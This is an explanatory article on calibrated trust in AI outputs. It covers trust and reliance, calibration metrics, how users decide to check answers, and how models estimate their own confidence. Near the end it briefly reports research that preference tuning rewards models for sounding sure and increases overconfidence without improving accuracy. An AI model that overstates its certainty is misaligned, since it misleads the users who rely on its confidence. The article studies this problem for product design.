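# Calibrated trust in AI outputs: verification, explainability and consistency as product requirements

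## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how reliable a system is on the task at hand. Users of AI products need it because the products' reliability varies. A chatbot built on a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to generate text) may summarise a contract correctly and then cite a court ruling that does not exist, in the same fluent prose. Users have to decide whether to act on each answer, check it or discard it.

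To help with that decision, product teams offer confidence figures, links to sources, explanations, consistent behaviour across repeated attempts, and independent checks. Any of these can become a product requirement, meaning a property with a stated level that the product can be tested against. To set the level, a team needs to know what the feature should improve, which is not simply the amount of trust.

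### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary of calibrated trust comes from older research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, where people supervised machines they could not fully understand. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. For an AI product, trust is the user's expectation that an answer will be right when they cannot be sure. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the answer, whatever the user feels about it.

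In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust then shapes the intention to rely on the system, and people act on that intention only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People who rate their own skill highly also tend to do the job by hand. People may also rely on a system they don't fully trust, as when a clerk with a quota pastes in answers he only half believes. A satisfaction survey therefore measures trust, while a log of accepted suggestions measures reliance, and a team that has only one of them should not infer the other from it.

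Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, had already named three ways the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on human performance. It can promote both misuse and disuse, so the product team may be responsible for a user's bad judgement.

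Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what a system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. For language models, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, prefer "undertrust" to "distrust", because the harm of trusting too little is a missed opportunity. Someone who trusts a chatbot moderately for everything may have about the right level of trust on average, but still trust it too much on tax law and too little on spelling. Lee and See call this low specificity, and they use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes greater from lesser capability.

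### The four cases

An answer is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts or rejects it.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Answer is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Acceptance rate, a common product measure, adds up the left-hand column of the table without separating correct advice from wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 studies of people taking AI advice and make the same objection to two popular measures. How often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer don't show whether the advice they took was right.

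Even a full table can't fully separate reliance from coincidence, because a user who accepts the AI's answer may have already reached it. Most of the studies in the review therefore record the user's own answer first, then show the AI's advice and allow a revision. Researchers can then count the revealing cases, in which the user either switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one or kept a right answer when the AI was wrong.

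The table can also unfairly count a good decision as overreliance. If a user accepts an answer that has a 95% chance of being right, the decision may have been a good one even if the answer turns out to be wrong. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, avoids this problem by defining overreliance as following a system despite evidence that it is unreliable or otherwise deficient, so the evidence available at the time matters as well as the outcome. This is the better standard for judging a single decision. The simple count is still useful over many decisions, since a user who keeps accepting wrong answers is either missing signs of error or has none to notice.

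Measuring calibrated trust requires knowing which answers were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many real decisions have no right answer to check against. Their example is a hiker who asks an AI tool for the shorter path, gets a correct answer, and then slips in a storm on a trail with no shelter. The tool had answered too narrow a question. This objection limits the method but doesn't invalidate it. A requirement about calibrated trust makes sense only where the answer can be checked, as with a date, a dosage or a piece of code, and not for questions like "should I take this job?"

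### Calibration and discrimination

Many systems can attach a confidence figure to an answer, either by computing it from the model's internal probabilities or by having the model write it out in words. These figures can be judged on calibration and discrimination. They are well calibrated when they match the share of answers that prove right, so about 80 of 100 answers given at 80% confidence should be right. They discriminate well when right answers tend to get higher figures than wrong ones.

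The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, took up from earlier work. The tester sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds in each bin the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

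Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in that bin, $n$ is the total number of answers in all $M$ bins, acc is the share of answers in a bin that are right, and conf is their average stated confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the confidence needed for acceptance falls. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the area as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer carries more confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer carries more confidence than every wrong one.

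Three imaginary systems show how much the two measures can differ. All three give the same 100 answers, 80 of which are right, and only the figures attached to those answers vary.

| System | Confidence figures | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sorted | 95% on 80 answers (76 right), 20% on the other 20 (4 right) | 0 | 0.875 |
| Inflated | 99% and 60% on those same two groups | 0.112 | 0.875 |

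The flat system is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the same point with a model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time. The inflated system ranks answers as well as the sorted system does but is poorly calibrated. A user who believes its figures will expect 60% of the weaker group to be right when only 20% are.

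Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination deserves more weight. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale, and AUROC depends only on how answers are ranked. The choice should depend on what the product does with the confidence figure. It has to be calibrated if users see it, but correct ranking is enough if the product only uses it to pick out answers for review. Discrimination is harder to add afterwards, though. A team can relabel 60% as 20% once it has the data, but no relabelling will make the flat system's figures separate good answers from bad.

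ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins, and errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose a product states 80% confidence in every answer, but is right 60% of the time on tax law and always right on spelling. With equal numbers of questions from each, its ECE is zero. A single figure for a whole product can therefore hide differences between tasks that a user needs to know about. Developers rarely publish even that figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the published technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

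### Three users and 100 answers

The same distinction applies to people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each receive the same 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Ana accepts them all. Ben has heard that the system is right 80% of the time, so he accepts 80 answers, chosen at random. Chloe also accepts 80, but she is good at telling which answers are right.

| User | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Good decisions |
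|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Ben | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Chloe | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 92 |

Ben and Chloe both accept answers at a rate that matches the system's accuracy, but only Chloe can tell right answers from wrong ones. She accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, while Ben accepts 80% of both. A user of the sorted system would get Chloe's results by accepting the answers it rates at 95% and rejecting those it rates at 20%. A user who treated the flat system's 80% as a quota for acceptance would get Ben's results, which are worse than those of Ana, who makes no effort.

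Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with picking out a signal from noise, gives a measure of this ability. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, compares the share of wrong answers that a user rejects ($H$) with the share of right answers that the user rejects ($FA$):

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(FA)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Ben's $d'$ is zero, and Chloe's is about 2.5. Ana rejects nothing, so her $d'$ is undefined. The common correction adds half a count to each tally. It would give her a $d'$ of about 0.5, even though she did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, merely because she saw four times as many right answers as wrong ones. A test of users needs enough wrong answers and enough rejections for $d'$ to be informative.

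The user's threshold, or how good an answer must look before the user accepts it, is separate from sensitivity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) restates Lee and See's idea in terms of sensitivity and threshold, defining overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy and agreement rates can hide a shift in the threshold, so two designs may look equal even though one has made its users more credulous.

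Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar split in terms of what mistakes cost. They compare a user with an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the user did. Whatever the user loses against that ideal is discrimination loss, from following the AI in the wrong cases. Whatever the ideal itself loses by being held to that frequency is reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too seldom. If perfect sorting were possible here, the best score would be 100 good decisions. Nobody who accepts everything can exceed 80, so Ana's shortfall of 20 is all reliance loss. Ben and Chloe accept the right number of answers, and their shortfalls of 32 and 8 are all discrimination loss. (The published framework is more forgiving. It sets the ideal by the information actually available, and it counts reliance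 only where the human's own answer and the AI's differ.)

### Raising trust and calibrating it

Now suppose a redesign makes the product look more authoritative and Ben starts to accept everything. As his trust rises, his acceptance rate goes from 80% to 100% and his good decisions go from 68 to 80. He still cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, though a product team might well call the redesign a success. Whether he is better off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If rejecting a right answer does one unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does nine, his old habits caused 160 units and his new ones cause 180. Rejecting all 100 answers would have caused only 80, and Chloe's decisions cause 40. With these harms, a user should accept only answers with a better than 90% chance of being right, and that rule is safe only if answers displayed with 95% confidence are right 95%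 of the time.

Raising trust and calibrating it are therefore different goals. Raising trust makes the user more willing to accept every answer, while calibrating it means that the user accepts more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. Lee and See's advice to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." The same advice applies to features that lower trust. A stern warning may reduce overreliance only because it makes users reject more answers, right and wrong alike. A test that counts only the errors they catch will still show an improvement, since a user who rejects all 100 answers catches every error.

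Verification, explanation and consistency give the user different kinds of evidence. An explanation gives reasons for an answer. A reader who can follow them may find a faulty step, although the reasons need not describe what actually produced the answer. Consistency means equivalent results when someone repeats or rewords a task. It lets users apply past experience with a system to later tasks, and pass^k, the chance of success on all of k attempts, is one way to measure it. But a system can also repeat the same mistake every time. Verification checks the output against something outside it, such as a source, a test or an expert. Because this checks the specific answer, the user needs to rely less on trust. It also takes time, so users still have to choose which answers to check.

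## How users decide whether to accept or check an answer

People rarely trust a chatbot to the same degree every time. Someone may send an email it drafted without rereading it, then look up a drug dose it gave. This is partly sensible, because checking always takes time but helps only when the answer is wrong. Even a user with a fixed opinion of a system should therefore check some answers and accept others. But the decision depends on quantities that users mostly cannot see, and the signs they rely on instead can mislead them.

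### Checking as a choice

A check is worth making when the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds what it costs:

$$p \times L \times c > k$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $L$ is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, $c$ is the chance that the check catches the error, and $k$ is the time or money spent on checking, in the same units as $L$. Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a mistake would take 200 minutes to rework, and a check would catch 80% of mistakes. The check saves 5% × 200 × 80% = 8 minutes on average, so it is worth doing if it takes 2 minutes but not if it takes 15.

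| Case | Chance of error | Loss | Chance of catching it | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 5% | 200 minutes | 80% | 8 minutes |
| Lower stakes | 5% | 10 minutes | 80% | 0.4 minutes |
| A weaker check | 5% | 200 minutes | 20% | 2 minutes |
| A more reliable system | 1% | 200 minutes | 80% | 1.6 minutes |

The last row shows that a better system can save time without reducing the number of errors that do harm. With the original system, a user who makes the 2-minute check every time still misses a fifth of the errors, so 1% of all answers are wrong and go unnoticed. With the better system, the check is no longer worth the time, and a user who sensibly stops checking also misses errors in 1% of answers.

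The formula doesn't account for false alarms, which a check can raise. Its loss term should also include only the extra harm of finding an error late, because a user who catches one early still has to find the right answer. The formula also overlooks that the person who decides whether to check may not be the one harmed by an error. An employee who forwards an AI summary without reading it saves a few minutes but may waste hours of his colleagues' time, so a check could be worthwhile for the company but not for him. Users can also give up on the tool altogether. CIO Dive reports that in a survey of 2,000 workers by Udacity, which sells training, three-quarters said they abandon AI tools mid-task. More than half of those blamed accuracy and quality, and nearly 40% said that correcting the output took too long.

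Users also have to decide when to stop checking. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, argues that people usually know when something they are making is finished, but someone checking AI work does not know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like. Users have to guess when to stop unless they have numbers like those above. In that example, an answer that passes the 2-minute check has about a 1% chance of still being wrong, so a second check of the same quality would save about 1.7 minutes, less than the time it takes.

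Users learn a system's error rate slowly from experience. In the example, the 2-minute check is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 1.25%, so it makes sense for a system that is wrong 5% of the time but not for one that is wrong 1% of the time. But the first system will still give 20 right answers in a row about 36% of the time, and the second about 82% of the time. A user therefore learns little from a good run about which system he has. A user who never checks learns even less, because he may count errors he missed as successes.

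People seem to weigh these things roughly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) draws on earlier research that treats looking for evidence as a choice weighed against time and effort. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues described a similar trade-off unprompted. They were more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more, when the answer seemed less logical, and when they were less able to settle the question from their own knowledge.

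### The cues people use

The stakes are the easiest term to judge, and people mention them often. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American AI users aged 16 to 29 in March 2025, and in May surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot. Survey respondents rated how important it would be to know when a chatbot was not confident in its response. Health ranked highest at 79%, followed by legal matters at 77% and financial planning at 72%. The figure was 59% for everyday needs such as recipes, and 42% for role-playing and entertainment.

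High stakes are a good reason to check an answer but not, by themselves, a reason to think it wrong. Users confuse the two. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants trusted the information "100%" where a mistake would be acceptable, and "more like 70-80%" where it had to be right. It is sensible to ask for more evidence before acting on an important answer. But an answer is not more likely to be correct because it is unimportant, if that is what the participant meant. A chatbot may, for example, be very reliable on common medicines and poor on the opening hours of a local museum.

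Users who know a subject can check an answer by reading it, which takes little effort and is likely to catch an error. Developers seem to use AI accordingly. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), a summary of the programming question-and-answer site's annual survey, reports that 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew and 61% to debug, but only 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. People without expertise have more to gain from an outside check, but may not realise it. Few of Ryser and colleagues' participants explained why they did not verify. One had thought that ChatGPT was reputable, and the researchers attributed most cases to missing knowledge.

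Executives and managers appear more likely than other workers to trust AI over their own judgment. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports an August survey of 5,002 US office workers who use AI, run by the research and media company Charter. About 33% of executives and 35% of managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16% of workers who manage nobody. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, suggests that AI is good at summaries and weaker on the specific problems that workers who manage nobody face more often. If so, executives may be right to trust the answers they see, or the errors in those answers may be the hardest to notice. The survey measured stated trust, so its results can't show which explanation is correct.

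Fluency is a worse guide, because a language model can write fluently about things it has got wrong. Ryser and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy whether or not they were accurate. People also trusted answers with references more, even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Length can also mislead, because a long answer may look thorough but takes longer to check and contains more claims that could be false. If each of 20 claims has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one is wrong.

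Many users decide whether to check an answer by whether something feels off. Several participants in Ryser and colleagues' study verified only answers that seemed strange or unclear, and the researchers propose adding intuition to the list of factors that shape trust in language models. Relying on intuition takes little effort, but it works best when errors look wrong. Hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that these models produce, often don't, so users who check only odd-looking answers can miss them.

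Time pressure can discourage users from checking an answer. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said she would open a source, but probably not if she was in a rush. Others had followed links to websites that were fake or did not exist, which made them doubt sources in general. Even so, a link could reassure users who didn't open it. One interviewee took it as a sign that the system had done research.

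The interviewees also wanted to know how confident the system was, partly to decide how much research to do themselves, but they disagreed on what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during an interview. One assumed that a highly confident system had already double-checked its answer. She would therefore skip her own check, even though no one had checked the answer.

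### How users adjust after an error

The formula suggests that users who encounter an invented fact should raise their estimate of the chance of error, at least for similar questions. Ryser and colleagues asked about this in an online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations and 14% were not sure. About half (49%) reported no change in their trust, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large one.

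The researchers describe this as recalibration, meaning that users keep using the tool but become choosier about when to believe it. Some survey responses fit that description. One participant had gone back to ordinary web searches for information, and another was a little suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. But trust would likely stay the same both in users who already allowed for errors and in users who ignored them, so unchanged trust is not evidence of good calibration. The survey can't distinguish these users because it did not test participants on right and wrong answers.

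The survey itself also caused some of the loss of trust. It showed participants an example of a hallucination, which immediately lowered the trust of a few who had not known of the problem in all AI output, presumably including output that was correct. One said that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

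People may also overestimate how strongly they would react. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees, asked to imagine a wrong answer with a high confidence label, said he would be "very mad" and would probably not use AI again. Yet in the survey 81% of respondents had received false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days, 19% of them quite often or very often, and all were still regular users. However, the sample excluded anyone who used AI less than monthly, so it would miss people driven away by errors. These figures come from the models of spring 2025, and users who encounter fewer errors today have fewer to learn from.

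### What people say about checking

In Warren and colleagues' survey, 94.7% of respondents verified answers some of the time, 14 out of 1,000 always did, and 39 never did. Respondents most often checked answers by looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other people had written about the topic. They least often asked the chatbot for a confidence rating or compared several chatbots.

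When respondents were asked why they double-checked answers, 58.5% said they wanted accuracy for themselves and 52.2% said they wanted it before sharing the information with others. Testing the AI's accuracy was a reason for 39.8%, and the importance of the subject was a reason for 38.9%. On average, respondents were close to neutral on whether they assumed answers were accurate until proven otherwise and on whether fact-checking took too much time. Nearly all (95.4%) felt at least somewhat able to evaluate an answer's accuracy, but the survey did not test this ability.

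Ryser and colleagues got a very different figure, with 38% of participants saying they always verify what they receive, 51% saying they do so selectively and 11% not at all. The samples differ, and Ryser and colleagues recruited partly through their own university. The questions probably matter too, because Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven specific steps, which makes "always" harder to claim. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they always verified output but then admitted that they relied on AI summaries uncritically. A summary saves time only if the reader doesn't read the original, so summaries are a likely exception to a general rule of checking.

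Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) is the newest large source on developers, and 14,304 people answered its question about trust in AI output. The most common answer, at 48.0%, was that they trust it when they can easily verify it. About a third based their trust on the stakes, with 16.3% trusting it for many tasks but not for important work decisions and another 16.3% trusting it only for low-risk tasks. Only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions, while 12.3% did not trust it for most work tasks.

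Stack Overflow presents these results as a jump in trust, from 31% of respondents last year to more than 87% now. The comparison looks unreliable because the two figures come from different kinds of questions. The 87% combines all four answers that mention trusting AI for something, including the one limited to low-risk tasks. The 2025 survey used a scale of trust and distrust in AI's accuracy, on which 46% expressed distrust and 3% high trust, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. A developer who distrusts AI's accuracy and so checks everything could have counted as distrustful in 2025 and trusting in 2026.

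The respondents are also not a random sample. They choose to take part and may not represent developers worldwide (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). In 2025, Stack Overflow recruited them mainly through its own channels (Waters, *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026). About 93% of those who answered considered it at least somewhat important that AI cites its sources. Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in that finding because it licenses what it advertises as verified technical knowledge to AI companies. Only 16% said they were visiting the site more often to check the source of an AI answer, though that figure leaves out people who check elsewhere or who visit as often as before.

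Surveys of other workers give mixed results, even when the same company conducts them. In April, Resume Now, which offers an AI résumé builder, found that 35% of more than 1,000 US workers rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it (Trade and Industry Development, *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output*, 2026). In August, Human Resources Director's *No AI takeover* (2026) reported another Resume Now finding, that nearly all workers rely on their own judgment before turning to AI. Both can be true, since a worker may think first and still use the output without reading it. Either finding also brings the company publicity. In a Connext Global survey, 70% of 1,000 US workers who use AI thought reliable AI needs human review, which is an opinion about what should happen (Human Resources Director, *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight*).

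A study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited by Ryser and colleagues, found that 66% of employees rely on AI output without checking its accuracy, and that more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. A trust score is a poor substitute for asking people what they do. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, from the same research programme, reports that AI adoption has increased markedly since 2022 while trust in AI has declined.

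### What users do in logged conversations

Biswas and Lin studied behaviour directly, using 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations. ShareChat holds conversations that users of several chatbots made public, and WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to be recorded. Each exchange pairs an answer with the user's next message, and in 368,644 of them the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. A language model sorted these replies into three kinds: checking (asking for evidence, reasons or confirmation), challenging (disputing the answer or offering a correction) and accepting (carrying on without doing either).

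Checking and challenging together made up 28.7% of these replies, but were unevenly spread across conversations. Among conversations with at least five such replies, the most sceptical tenth had rates of about 71% or more. Of the conversations that began with technical help, 14.0% fell into that tenth, compared with 5.2% of those that began with writing. This fits the part of the formula that covers the effort of checking, because a developer can run code and see it fail, while prose has no equivalent test. A higher rate of errors in technical answers could also explain the difference, but the study did not measure error rates.

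User scrutiny was 25.5 percentage points more common after an earlier reply that showed it. Most of that gap came from differences between conversations, and the link was much smaller when Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation. Users were sceptical throughout some conversations, perhaps because of the user or the task, and the logs provide only limited evidence that questioning one answer makes a user more suspicious of the next.

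The wording of an answer made little difference either. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. Biswas and Lin could predict the user's reply only weakly from features of the answer alone, such as hedges, links and refusals (AUROC 0.551, where 0.5 is chance). Their predictions were better, but still weak, when they instead used the conversation's opening topic, the type of request and the point reached in the conversation (0.592).

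Those signals often came without a link to a source. Phrases that appeal to research, reports, experts or another authority appeared in 31.9% of the answers, and explicit links in only 1.33%. An answer that appealed to an authority was hardly more likely than other answers to contain a link. A small audit suggested that about a third of the phrase matches were false. Correcting for that lowers the ratio of appeals to links from about 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1.

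The figure for links probably understates how often users saw them. Perplexity is a search product built around cited answers, yet links appear in only 0.5% of its answers in the data. Among its answers with citation-like wording, 39.8% had no source in the released records. Some of these answers may have shown sources on screen that were lost in the export. The study therefore shows a gap between authority and evidence in the saved conversations, but it is weaker evidence of the gap on screen.

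The 28.7% figure has limits. One human reviewer agreed with the model on 89% of the replies it had labelled as checking and 92% of those it had labelled as challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed. Users count as accepting an answer even if they searched the web, found it correct and carried on. Asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although it doesn't verify the answer because the reply comes from the system that made the claim. The logs mostly capture questions put to the chatbot, and asking it for a confidence rating was among the rarest checks in Warren and colleagues' survey. The most common check was looking elsewhere online, which the logs don't record.

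The survey and the logs therefore conflict less than they seem to. Someone who questions one answer in four can truthfully say he verifies "sometimes", and the logs would not show anything he looked up elsewhere. A claim to check every answer is much harder to believe. Warren and colleagues cite experiments in which people often left the links beside an answer unopened, even though opening one is among the easiest checks available.

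Neither source records whether the answers were right, so neither shows whether people check the answers that need checking. A product team could not use these totals to tell Chloe from Ben, who chose answers at random. To distinguish such users, the team would have to give them tasks with known answers and record their searches outside the product as well as their replies within it.

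## How a model estimates its chance of being right

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it might write next, but it has no built-in measure of whether an answer is true. Developers can use those probabilities, or further replies from the same model, to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. The main methods differ in what they need and in which errors they miss.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed | Extra computing |
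|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The answer as written | Probability of that wording | The model's probabilities | Almost none |
| P(True) | The question and the answer, shown to the model again | Probability that the model picks "correct" | The model's probabilities | One short query |
| Stated confidence | A request for a number | A figure from 0 to 100 | Text only | One line or one short query |
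| Semantic entropy | Several answers to the same question | How much their meanings vary | Text only, in its simplest form | Several full answers, plus comparisons |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one of the tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of about 0.68.

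The probability a model assigns to its answer is the probability of a wording, which can be very different from the probability of a claim. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It is Paris" 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" 0.15. All three make the same claim, which has a total probability of 95%, but the most likely wording gets only 50%. Long answers also score lower than short ones, because each further token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems, since the answer is a single letter, so results on them may make the method look better than it is. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, also cites older research in which these probabilities were poorly calibrated and generalized poorly to other subjects.

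### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022. The model answers a question, then the developer shows it the question and answer in a fresh chat and asks whether the answer is correct, offering two lettered options. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the letter for "correct". Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked with the options in both orders and averaged the results. A related figure, P(IK), is estimated by asking whether the model knows the answer before it has written one, so a product can decline without generating an answer.

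A team has to recalibrate the raw figure before treating it as a chance of being right. To do this, the team collects questions with known answers, finds how often answers with a raw figure of, say, 0.9 are right, and reports that share instead. Moon measured the effect of this recalibration on OLMo 3 7B, a small open model. The product answered only if P(True) exceeded 75%. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost three, and declining scored zero. With the raw figures, the average score was −0.887, far worse than declining every question. Recalibration raised the average to −0.042 with 100 labelled questions, +0.023 with 200 and +0.036 with 2,540.

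The labelled questions also have to resemble the questions users ask. Moon recalibrated 12 versions of small open models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied the correction to PopQA, which covers both well-known and obscure subjects. At the 75% threshold, the models scored worse on average than if they had declined every question. Recalibrating on PopQA and applying the correction to TriviaQA produced cautious estimates, which did less harm.

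### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses the prompt "Please output your confidence as an integer between 0 and 100 inclusive." This works with any chatbot. But the model generates the number the same way it generates other text, so the number may not match how often the model is right. The number also depends on how the developer words the request.

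*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities. The token probabilities had an advantage because the researchers had already corrected them against known answers. Stated confidence helped predict when a model would decline to answer even after accounting for token probabilities, so it contains some information that they don't.

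Models had much larger calibration errors in early tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Most had errors above 70%, and all reported accuracies were below 30%. For example, a model that states 85% confidence but is right 10% of the time has an error of 75 points. Because these were early models facing questions far beyond their ability, the results don't show how well current models are calibrated.

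### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with the wording problem by measuring uncertainty over meanings. The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens. Another model, which judges whether one statement implies another, then helps to sort the answers into groups that mean the same thing. Entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

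$$H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. Suppose a model gives ten answers when asked what year a bridge opened. Seven give the year as 1932, two as 1930 and one as 1928. The groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80.

| Groups among ten answers | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten agree | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| All ten differ | 2.30 |

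Low entropy suggests that an answer is more trustworthy. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy detected errors better than token-level measures, both in question answering and in longer text. But entropy is not the probability that an answer is right. An even split between two answers has lower entropy than a 7, 2 and 1 split among three, although its most common answer has less support. Displaying a percentage in a product therefore also requires labelled answers.

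The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats. If the model has learned a widely copied mistake and answers 1930 all ten times, the entropy is zero, as it would be if 1930 were right. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect arbitrary wrong answers, which they call confabulations. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes these as answers that can contradict one another across samples.

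Two examples from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) show the difference. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3, an open model, gave three different wrong dates, which semantic entropy would flag. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3. Answers that fall into two groups have an entropy of at most 0.69, so these ten wrong answers would look more certain than those in the bridge example, where most of the answers agree.

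All of these methods are hard to apply to long answers. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that uncertainty in a long response can lie in many separate claims and in the relations between them. One figure for a page of text doesn't show which sentence to check, and a figure for every claim multiplies the computation. *U-Lens* also lists methods that examine a model's internal mechanisms, which a team can use only with access to the model itself.

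### How training changes confidence

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce good calibration. It penalises the model for giving low probability to the text that came next. If the model systematically gave too much probability to some class of answers, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct such errors. GPT-4's results on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this account. The pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning.

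Later training often rewards answers that people prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so this training can reward a model for sounding sure. Moon compared four open model families before and after preference tuning. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions (the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy) rose by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed.

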